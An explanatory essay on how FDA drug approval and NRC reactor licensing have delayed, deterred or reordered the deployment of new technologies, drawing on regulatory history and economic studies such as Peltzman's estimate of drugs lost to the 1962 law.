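# Drug approval and reactor licensing as brakes on the deployment of technology

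## What is a product licence, and how could one slow a technology?

A product licence is permission from a public authority to sell or operate a product. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a new medicine, and from the federal nuclear regulator to run a reactor. The applicant must first produce evidence, and the authority can refuse. Governments created these systems to protect patients and people who live near power stations, but they also delay deployment, because a company can't sell or operate even a working design until it has gathered the evidence and officials have reviewed it.

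Suppose that inventors, perhaps with AI doing much of the research, came up with many technologies at almost the same time. Some might be dangerous, and others might protect people against those dangers. Could licensing still affect timing by setting the order in which they were deployed? Invention here means that a working design exists, and deployment means use at scale outside tests. Medicines and reactors offer decades of experience with a public authority deciding whether an invention can be deployed.

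### How a licence differs from liability, standards and bans

Under a product licence, nobody may market or operate a product until a public authority has judged the required evidence and given permission. Political scientists call this approval regulation. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, trace the regulator's power to its ability to compel firms to run experiments before a product reaches the market, and its ability to veto the product's entry or withdraw it afterwards. Many other rules include a veto but don't require experiments. For example, a city that caps the number of taxis can refuse a driver entry, but the driver doesn't have to run a trial to be admitted. Under approval regulation, permission depends on the experiments, and Carpenter and colleagues see the same link in professional licences that require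 an examination and permits that require an environmental assessment. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a regime deserves serious consideration for the most advanced AI models.

The case for compulsory experiments is strongest where users cannot judge a product for themselves. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) points out that a medicine's risks and benefits differ between patients and only show up in controlled studies of large groups, which no single doctor can run. A firm may have little reason to run them. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that earns the same income whether its product is good or harmful. Without regulation, that firm introduces the product at once and never withdraws it. Real firms care about their reputations, so the model overstates the problem, but it isolates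 the effect of a licence.

Liability leaves the firm free to sell and makes it pay afterwards if the product causes harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. The ability to pay matters most for very large accidents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines injurers who could cause more harm than their assets would cover. A firm worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether its accident costs that much or fifty times more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger accident. Shavell (1983) broadly concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or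 the environment need direct constraints.

Product standards also apply before anything goes wrong. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, distinguish rules that act before an accident from liability that acts after it, and ask whether the two are substitutes or complements. If there is a standard for the flame resistance of mattresses, for example, any maker who meets it can start selling without waiting for an individual decision. The drawback is that someone has to know in advance what a safe product looks like, and with a new technology often no one does.

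In practice governments mix these tools. Henry and colleagues rank sectors roughly by how much each relies on prior approval. Ordinary consumer products need little prior approval but face a lot of liability, aircraft face lenient certification and significant liability, and medicines face demanding clinical trials but few successful lawsuits. They cite an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to FDA approval for a drug and three to seven years for a medical device, compared with less than two years of tests for the Boeing 737 MAX. The twelve years include research that a careful firm would do anyway, so the licence itself adds less than that.

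A regulator could also let products out early and withdraw the bad ones, which has some merit because trials cannot reveal everything. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose side effects become clear only after they begin, when reversing course is costly. That cost depends on the product. A drug company can stop shipping pills within days, but a reactor's owner has already spent the money on construction.

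A ban forbids a product regardless of the evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that bans could hold against a technology with large commercial potential, at least if many independent states could pursue it without rare materials or large factories. He accepted that an imperfectly enforced rule may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive. He notes that people benefit from door locks even though locks do not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opponents of nuclear power achieved something close to a ban on certain reactor types, without any law forbidding them, by raising costs until nobody developed them. A licence always leaves a legal way to proceed, but it can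 have the same result if obtaining it is expensive enough.

### Delay, deterrence and reordering

People tend to use the word "slow" for three different effects that a licence can have on a technology. Delay means that a product arrives later than it otherwise would have, deterrence means that nobody develops it, and reordering means that two products arrive in a different order.

Carpenter and Ting's 2007 model, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, helps show how a single rule can produce more than one of these. Nobody in the model knows a product's true quality, which lies between 0 and 1. The firm initially expects a quality of θ/n, as if it had already seen θ successes in n trials. Each further experiment adds one to n, and each success adds one to θ. The firm may run up to two experiments before it applies or gives up. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does.

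In an invented example, the regulator's bar is 0.41, a strong product starts at 4/10 and a weak one starts at 3/10. One success lifts the strong product to 5/11, or about 0.45, which clears the bar. The weak product reaches only 4/11 after one success and 5/12, or about 0.42, after two, so it clears the bar one experiment later. If its first experiment fails, even a success in the next leaves it at 4/12, and the firm drops it. In the full model, the regulator cannot see the firm's starting estimate and has to infer it partly from how long the firm kept testing, so it sometimes misjudges.

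In the model, firms anticipate the regulator's decision, and those with bad prospects never apply. The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to deterrence, since a regulator that approves nearly every application may still have kept many products from being submitted. Danzon and Keuffel observe that regulation burdens drugs for rare diseases most, because some of its costs are the same however small the market and raise the expected sales a drug needs to break even.

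The simplest way to tell these effects apart in the historical record is to compare the years before and after a law, but other things can change at the same time. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new medicine works. Danzon and Keuffel report that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) fell from 233 in the five years before the change to 93 in the five years after. However, the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused birth defects in Europe, had just made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries.

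Comparing Britain with the United States partly addresses this problem. Britain had a strong drug industry and went through the same scandal, but required no proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in a study reviewed by Danzon and Keuffel, found that new drugs per unit of research spending fell about threefold in Britain during the 1960s and about sixfold in the United States. The difference is a rough estimate of the American law's effect. If anything, it is too low, because British firms also developed drugs for the American market, so the American rules would have discouraged them too.

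One could also compare licensed products with similar unlicensed ones. American dietary supplements, for instance, need no FDA approval before sale, although their makers cannot make explicit health claims without supporting trials. But a firm with a patentable compound that could pass the trials will usually prefer to license it as a medicine, because health insurers then pay for it. The remaining supplements are therefore a biased sample of what an unlicensed medicine market would contain.

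Delay is the easiest effect to document, because a historian can compare the dates on which the same product reached two countries. Deterred products have no arrival date, so the only evidence of deterrence is that there are fewer products than one would expect. To show that a licence changed the order in which products arrived, a historian needs the invention and arrival dates of at least two products and some reason to think they would have arrived in a different order without the licence. The best evidence would be a pair that arrived in one order where a licence applied and in the opposite order where it did not.

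### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can approve a harmful product or reject a good one. Borrowing terms from statistics, Carpenter and Ting call the first mistake a Type I error and the second a Type II error. They also count delaying a good product as a Type II error.

Carpenter and Ting's example of a wrong approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after patients taking it in a trial had twice as many heart attacks and strokes as the control group. In a controversial memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist suggested that the drug's use had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their example of a wrongly withheld product is alprenolol, a beta-blocker (a drug that reduces the workload of the heart). William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated that its late introduction caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim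 plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming or refuting it.

The two estimates differ in quality because deaths caused by a harmful drug are easier to identify than deaths caused by the lack of a useful one. A family can find out that a relative who died of a heart attack had been taking Vioxx, but not that alprenolol would have saved a particular relative. To count the deaths alprenolol would have prevented, one has to imagine what would have happened if it had been on sale. Even Carpenter and Ting, who analysed 25 years of FDA approvals, tested their predictions only on measures of wrong approval.

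Critics of the FDA argue that this difference in visibility pushes officials towards caution. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but left a small number of patients temporarily paralysed. Such mistakes bring congressional hearings and can end an official's career. A 2016 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the press rarely notices when regulators hold back a good product, and that manufacturers hesitate to complain for fear of antagonising the agency or alarming investors. In *Drug Evaluations*, Intriligator likewise describes American drug testing as biased towards avoiding wrong approvals.

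These arguments about incentives do not establish how many months of delay the incentives produce. Regulators can also face pressure to approve a product faster when the people waiting for it know they are waiting. Danzon and Keuffel note that the FDA created a special review category to speed up AIDS drugs, and Carpenter and Ting expect groups representing patients with a particular disease to push for quicker approval.

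An official who is unsure can also wait for more data. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) treats approval as the problem of deciding when to stop waiting. Carpenter and Ting explain that in a model of this type, the regulator always accepts good products eventually, though they may come late. This assumes that the firm keeps producing data. A firm that runs out of money cannot do so, and the delay may then lead it to abandon a good product.

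### When a licence changes the order of arrival

The effect on timing comes down to a short sum:

arrival date = invention date + licensing delay + build-out time

The licensing delay is the time that the licence adds. It includes the authority's review and any testing that the firm would have skipped or done later without the rule. Build-out time is the time between permission and use at scale. It may be short for a pill and very long for a fleet of reactors.

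Now take two products, A and B, with A invented first. For B to arrive before A, A's three terms must add up to a later date than B's. If the build-out times are equal they cancel, and what remains is:

delay of A − delay of B > invention date of B − invention date of A

A licence puts B into use before A, the earlier invention, only if it delays A longer than B by more than the gap between the inventions. A rule that delays both products by ten years has a large effect on society but doesn't change their order. If the inventions are twenty years apart, the licence has to delay A over twenty years longer than B, which is a lot to expect of any agency. If they are a few weeks apart, a slightly slower review of A could be enough. A licence is therefore most likely to determine the order when the inventions are close together and the authority treats the products differently. If B also takes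 longer to deploy, the difference in delays has to cover that extra time too.

The terms are not fully independent. A firm that expects a long delay may never start the research, so there is no invention date to enter. A licence may also shorten the build-out. In the model of Carpenter and colleagues, the compulsory experiments give users better information about quality, so more of them take up the approved products. The researchers caution that they left out many costs of regulation. The sum applies to each country separately, since a licence in one country does not hold back a product in another.

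Choosing the order on purpose is called differential technological development. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into a principle for governments and funders, with the preferential support of low-emission energy as their main precedent. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that lower it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce its dangers without changing it, and substitutes offer similar benefits at less risk. The principle works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Nielsen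 is less sure that the effects can be foreseen. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts feared that it would make a first strike more tempting. Vaccines protect people, but a state planning biological warfare could use them to shield its own side. He has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. An agency that wanted to license technologies in a chosen order would have to settle such disagreements before it knew which application to hold back.

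## How do a new drug and a new reactor get permission?

### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without proving anything about it. Danzon and Keuffel describe a 1906 law that banned false statements on labels but required no evidence. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made a company file an application showing that its new drug was safe when used according to its proposed label. The company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not reject the application within 180 days.

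The most famous application under this law was for the sedative thalidomide, which the German firm Chemie Grünenthal had patented in 1954. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell it. Clarke (2012), in *50 Years Ago*, writes that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician it had just hired. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, a Merrell executive phoned, wrote and visited to press for approval. Kelsey expected clinical data, but the company relied on anecdotal testimony, and she refused.

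Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies. WETA counts 17 cases in the United States, and the FDA estimates that the drug affected more than 10,000 children across 46 countries. Nobody had linked the drug to birth defects when Kelsey first objected, but she didn't have to show that it was harmful, because the law put the burden of proof on the company. The delay also helped her, since the evidence of harm came from countries that had already allowed the drug.

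Congress was already holding hearings on drug prices and on medicines that might not work, and thalidomide gave new force to the push for reform. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, according to the FDA. Danzon and Keuffel list the main changes. Companies now had to prove efficacy as well as safety, usually with controlled trials. The FDA gained authority over clinical testing and manufacturing, and companies could promote a drug only for its approved uses. Congress also removed the 180-day limit, so a company that had heard nothing from the FDA could no longer sell its drug, however long it had waited.

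### Trials, review and monitoring

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer chooses a compound and tests it in laboratories and animals. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from a technology think tank in Washington, puts this work at five to six years. The developer then sends the FDA its results and a plan for the first human trial. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an ethics committee agrees. The FDA can still halt the trial later if the risks look unreasonable.

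In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III may involve thousands of patients, whom researchers assign at random to the drug or to a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment). Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. A Phase III trial is usually the pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence that the drug works. Danzon and Keuffel note that these trials were originally meant to establish efficacy, but that the requirements grew over time to cover rare harms and harms that build up over years of use.

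BIO (2021), the trade association of the American biotechnology industry, put the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 10.5 years. Only 7.9% of the programmes that entered Phase I between 2011 and 2020 could expect to get that far. The averages break down roughly as follows:

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 52% |
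| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group, and at what risk? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Application and review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives the overall chance of about 8%. The trials take 9.2 of the 10.5 years, so if the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, the average drug would reach patients only 1.3 years sooner. Officials affect timing much more through the evidence they demand than through how quickly they review it. They review applications to deadlines, and companies help fund this work through user fees.

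The table also shows where drugs fail. Of every 100 programmes that enter Phase I, about nine lead to an application, and the FDA rejects roughly one of those. Companies abandon the other 91 or so themselves, as Carpenter and Ting's model would predict, because trial results are disappointing or because they no longer expect the drug to be profitable.

Success rates appear to be falling. An earlier BIO analysis gave drugs entering Phase I a 9.6% chance of approval, and Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives 6.7% for the decade from 2014 to 2023. The decline can't all be attributed to the FDA, because a shift towards cancer research would lower the average even if the rules stayed the same. In the earlier BIO data, the rate was 11.9% without cancer drugs. ITIF lists stricter regulation as one possible cause of falling research productivity, alongside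 a move towards harder diseases.

Measured success rates also depend on the method of counting. Citeline counts each combination of a drug and a disease separately, so a drug that fails against two cancers and succeeds against a third adds two failures and one success. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier estimates for short time frames and for biases in how they track drugs from phase to phase. It instead compares the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number that win a first approval.

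Covid-19 vaccines took an average of seven months to go from the first human trial to emergency authorisation, compared with a median of nine years and four months for vaccines approved in the previous five years, according to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021). The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster they were, since an emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a full approval. The Covid-19 vaccines also had advantages that few other products have: governments paid companies to prepare for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was so widespread that infections accumulated quickly in the trials.

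Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials, the chance of seeing even one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval. It can require new warnings or further studies and, in serious cases, withdraw approval.

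### The Atomic Energy Act and the first reactor licences

Unlike drug regulators, who dealt with an existing industry, the first reactor regulators were also supposed to help create one. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a near-monopoly over nuclear technology and set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then opened nuclear power to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this change mostly to officials' fear of losing prestige to the Soviet Union and Britain. The act also gave the AEC three jobs: to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards.

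Under the Act, permission came in two stages. A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to load fuel and run it. Engineers did not yet know enough to write universal standards, so AEC staff judged each design individually, with advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. A company could get its construction permit without a finished design if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. The AEC left the remaining questions for the operating licence stage.

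One early application showed the danger of this approach. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the water-cooled type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there was too little information to be confident that the plant could run safely at that site. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. They also refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

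*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) recounts an objection to the permit from John Jennings, a union leader. He worried that if the AEC found the reactor unsafe after the company had spent $40 million on it, the AEC might let it run anyway because of the money spent. A drug company can also lose a fortune when the FDA refuses its application, but the FDA did not permit that spending on the understanding that the drug would probably be safe enough.

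Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent, requiring it to publish its reports and ordering the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill, the Price-Anderson Act, contained accident cover that it badly wanted. The act provided $500 million of government cover for reactor accidents, on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered. General Electric had warned that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois without such a law. Because the government was now taking on much of the liability for a large accident, it had more reason to license reactors carefully.

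The AEC continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power until the 1970s. By then critics said the two roles conflicted, and President Nixon wanted to cut the time needed to bring a reactor into service from ten years to six. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975, took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research and development.

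### Two steps under Part 50

The older procedure still exists and is called Part 50, after its place in the federal regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024), a guide from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, describes the steps. A company usually talks to NRC staff before it applies, so that both can find gaps in the evidence early. It then submits a preliminary safety report on the design and the site, an environmental report, and proof that it can pay for construction. The staff have 30 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review.

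The staff then study possible accidents, the site and the plans for handling radioactive waste, and they can keep asking the company for more information. The advisory committee independently checks the staff's work. After the hearings, the NRC's commissioners vote on whether to issue the construction permit.

When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies again. It has to describe the plant as built, explain how it will train staff and handle emergencies, and set limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure inside the reactor. The regulator's staff and the advisory committee review the plant a second time before the commissioners vote. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years. Walker and Wellock note that Congress based this figure on how long utilities needed to pay off coal and other fossil-fuel plants, not on evidence about how reactors age. Owners can apply to renew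 a licence for 20 years at a time.

Part 50 lets a company start building before it has finished the design, but the company cannot be sure it will be allowed to operate the reactor. The NRC may change its rules during construction and require a backfit, a change to a plant that is already licensed or under construction. Opponents can also challenge the operating licence in court after the company has spent most of the money.

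The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and had an operating licence by 1960. The same process took from 1973 to 1990 for Seabrook in New Hampshire. These periods don't measure review time, because they include construction and Seabrook was more than six times as powerful. But part of Seabrook's delay arose because the governor of Massachusetts, who had no formal vote on the licence, refused to help plan an evacuation of the part of the state within the plant's ten-mile emergency zone. The NRC eventually adopted a rule that assumed state officials would help in a real emergency, and licensed the plant on that basis.

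### One step under Part 52

In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative called Part 52. Its central feature is the combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation. The company has to provide nearly all of the evidence, including an essentially complete design, before it starts to build. This reduces the risk that it will finish a plant it isn't allowed to run, but it can't put off the difficult questions.

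Part 52 also lets companies get a reactor design and a site approved separately. A reactor developer can apply for a design certification without choosing a site. If the NRC approves the design, it writes it into its regulations for 15 years, and later applicants can refer to it. A utility can get an early site permit, valid for up to 20 years, before it chooses a reactor. In principle, officials have relatively little left to review when a utility combines a certified design with an approved site.

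The reviews have still taken years. Bowen and colleagues cite an NRC task force that in 2007 expected a combined licence to take about 42 months, 30 for the technical and environmental reviews and 12 for hearings. Florida Power and Light applied in June 2009 to build two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. The staff finished their main reviews in late 2016, and the commissioners held the final hearing in December 2017, eight and a half years after the application. The utility had chosen the AP1000, which the NRC had already certified and had licensed at four other sites. NRC staff nevertheless spent about 89,000 hours on the safety and environmental reviews. Some of that work was unavoidable, because a new site has its own geology, flood risks and neighbours.

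A combined licence does not guarantee that anyone will build the plant. Bowen and colleagues list eight sites that received one over two decades, but White and Lutz count only two reactors licensed under Part 52 among the 94 operating in 2024, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The other 92 were licensed under Part 50. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to create a third route, Part 53, for advanced reactors.

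### Hearings, environmental review and fees

A reactor application can lead to two kinds of hearing. One is a contested hearing, which members of the public can request, normally within 60 days of the official notice. They must show that the plant could affect them, for example because they live within 50 miles of it, and raise a specific safety or environmental problem. A board, usually made up of one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to hear the complaint. Either side can appeal to the commissioners. The dispute over Turkey Point lasted from 2010 to 2017, alongside the staff's own review.

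The mandatory hearing takes place even if nobody objects. It dates from the 1957 law, but since 1962 Congress has required it only for permission to build. Members of the public can watch and send written comments, but only the company, the NRC's staff and the commissioners take part. In 1957 congressional staff expected the hearing to take about a day. At Turkey Point it took about four and a half hours, but the NRC's technical staff spent 5,591 hours preparing for it and answering questions.

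Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, want Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing. They argue that it rarely uncovers anything after years of review, and that the public can now read the documents online. Their case is persuasive, but the saving in staff time would be modest. The 5,591 hours equaled about 6% of the time staff spent on the main reviews, though removing the hearing could also take months off the schedule. In July 2024 the commissioners voted to replace the oral hearing with written statements, which the NRC expected to cut the process from about four months to eight weeks.

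The environmental review runs alongside the safety review. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions, and a 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant forced the AEC to apply it more fully. For a new reactor, the NRC normally writes a full environmental impact statement, publishes a draft and responds to comments. Sometimes it can write a shorter assessment instead. In 2024 the staff completed one for Hermes 2, a reactor project in Tennessee, because they had already written a full statement for the company's first Hermes project.

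Applicants pay for most of this by the hour. White and Lutz give a rate of $317 per staff hour for 2024, and they report the NRC's estimates of what an average review costs:

| Permission | Average NRC staff hours | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 29,104 | $11.5 million |
| Combined licence | 89,261 | $31.8 million |
| Design certification | 179,395 | $53.8 million |

The NRC bills applicants by the hour for its reviews, so they pay more when officials are slow or uncertain. A design unlike any the NRC has seen is likely to take more hours, so its developer may pay more than a rival with a familiar design. Applicants also pay their own engineers, lawyers and consultants, and once a power reactor is running, its owner pays an annual fee, which was about $5.5 million in 2024. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 roughly halved the review fees for advanced reactors from October 2025.

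### A product in millions of copies and a plant on one site

The FDA approves a drug once for a particular use, and the company can then make millions of identical pills. The company must still meet manufacturing standards, but it doesn't need a new approval for each batch or hospital, so it can spread the very large cost of trials over millions of patients. A reactor licence, by contrast, has usually covered one plant on one site. At Turkey Point, a commissioner asked about hurricanes, rising seas and nearby crocodiles, which were questions about the site rather than the AP1000 design.

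Design certification makes reactors a little more like drugs, because one long review can serve many plants. Part 52 also offers a manufacturing licence, which lets a company build major reactor components in a factory before it has permission for a particular site. Both save the most when companies build many copies of the same reactor. A company that certifies a design and sells only two reactors spreads the cost of certification over just those two.

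The two regimes also differ in what counts as evidence. A drug company can give its product to thousands of people and compare them with thousands who did not take it, but nobody can build a thousand reactors to measure how often they melt down. For an unfamiliar design, the NRC accepts a combination of analysis, test programmes and operating experience, or a company may build a prototype with extra safety features. Much of the case for safety still rests on calculations about possible accidents.

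Those calculations can be wrong. In 1970 and 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real one. They let the ordinary cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The result showed that the methods engineers used to predict such accidents were less reliable than they had thought. It did not prove that the real systems would fail, because, as Walker and Wellock stress, the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

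Engineers later developed probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to cause an accident. When the NRC compiled such estimates for core meltdowns, it found that the true risk could be ten times higher or lower than estimated. The FDA can often reduce its uncertainty about a drug by asking for a larger trial. The NRC has fewer ways to reduce its uncertainty, so it has tended to require extra layers of protection instead. In 1997 the commissioners insisted on a water spray system inside the containment building of a new Westinghouse design, even though the risk assessments indicated the plant was safe enough without it.

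## How much has drug approval delayed new medicines?

Congress changed the American drug approval system sharply in 1962, when it began to require proof that a medicine works, and again in 1992, when it made drug companies pay for faster reviews. Researchers have estimated the effects of these laws by comparing the years before and after them, and the United States with other countries, mainly Britain. Some counted the drugs that seemed to be missing, and others measured how late drugs arrived. The counts are more dramatic than the measurements of delay, but less certain.

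### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he tried to work out how many new drugs Americans would have had if the 1962 law had never passed. He assumed that drug companies aim to have a certain number of chemical formulas on the market, and that this target grows with the number of prescriptions people buy and the amount they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between the target and what they have already developed:

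new drugs in a year = k × (target number of formulas − number already developed)

Peltzman fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. When he put in the later figures for prescriptions and doctors, the equation predicted an average of 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962. Companies introduced only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, a shortfall of about 200 drugs over the eight years.

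Henninger's *Drug Lag* summarises Peltzman's result as a fall from 43 drugs a year in the decade before the law to 16 in the decade after, but Peltzman's table gives 41.5 a year for 1951 to 1962. The 43 probably comes from the last four of those years, when the average was 43.5.

Launches fell steeply over the four years in that average, from 63 new drugs in 1959 to only 27 just before Congress passed the law, so the law can't have started the decline. Peltzman replied that his equation accounted for nearly all of this earlier fall, because a burst of launches narrows the gap and leaves companies with less to add in the following years. The equation also predicted that launches would then recover to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s, but they never did. His case depends on that predicted recovery, which he calculated from only fifteen annual observations.

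Using different data, Peltzman also compared 42 parts of the drug market in 1960–62 to see how the number of new drugs varied with each part's size and growth. On that basis, launches in 1963–70 should have been 6% above their 1960–62 level, but they were 57% below it. This supports his first result, though market size and growth explained only 14% of the variation between the 42 markets.

### A 5–10% tax on medicines

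The harm from having fewer new drugs depends on how valuable the missing ones would have been. Peltzman measured this value by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. A patient who would pay $10 for a $6 prescription gains $4. He estimated that the drugs introduced in a typical year before the law gave buyers a surplus of about $52 million a year, compared with $10 million for those introduced in a typical year after it. Because drugs stay in use for a long time, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss. At 10% interest, this is equivalent to a lump-sum loss of $420 million for each year's new drugs, or about 8% of annual drug sales.

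Before 1962, however, buyers may have been paying for drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if so, doctors would have given up on those drugs as they gained experience. Drugs launched in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets both one and four years after launch, although their relative prices slipped a little. After adjusting for the small drop in demand, he put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, which he compared to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

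The argument is weakest in assuming that doctors would notice when a drug failed. Many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless pill will still see some of them recover. Trials compare the drug with a placebo for this reason. Danzon and Keuffel note that other economists, including Peter Temin, questioned Peltzman's methods, and that Peltzman may have understated the law's benefits and overstated its costs.

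Peltzman checked his results against expert opinion. The American Medical Association had evaluated 80 of the drugs launched in 1960–62, and he classed 16 of them as possibly ineffective or no better than an alternative. For 1964–70, the figure was 9 out of 94. The share of doubtful drugs fell from 20% to about 10%, which suggests that the law did some of what Congress intended. But removing doubtful drugs can't explain most of the decline in new drugs. If the law had removed every doubtful drug and nothing else, the number of new drugs would have fallen from about 41 a year to 33, but it actually fell to 16.

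The tax estimate also leaves out safety. Reason's *Trends* (1973) describes Peltzman's separate comparison of the effects of two more years of testing. Delaying a typical important drug, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical disaster like thalidomide would save $100 million. He thought the loss was at least as likely as the saving. But he declined to turn this into an annual figure because such events are so rare, and the answer would change a great deal with a different drug or disaster.

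### Britain as a control

Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law could account for the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected that his equation includes only the demand for drugs. If anything else made drugs harder to invent after 1962, his method attributes the resulting decline to the law.

Two other possible causes were a shortage of easy discoveries, which the FDA's commissioner blamed, and the caution that followed thalidomide. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that thalidomide would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Better methods of detecting harm might also have led companies to run more tests for their own protection.

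An earlier study by Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of exhausting the easy discoveries. He used the number of drugs introduced in previous years as a measure of how many discoveries remained. His results implied that the law had more than tripled the research spending needed to produce a given number of drugs, and that exhaustion had raised it too. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of exhaustion was no longer statistically significant. That may only mean that Baily's measure was poor, since nobody can count the remaining discoveries.

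Britain offered a way around this problem, because its chemists had access to the same science but worked without an efficacy rule until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues counted the new drugs that each country discovered and introduced for every million dollars of research about five years earlier:

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
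| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

These figures produce the sixfold American decline and threefold British decline mentioned earlier. To estimate the law's effect, the researchers assumed that none of the British decline before 1971 came from regulation. They applied the same rate of decline to the United States, about 15% a year in their simplest version, and attributed the rest of the American decline to the 1962 law. They estimated that the law raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 over its first decade, depending on the version, which was more than a third of the total increase.

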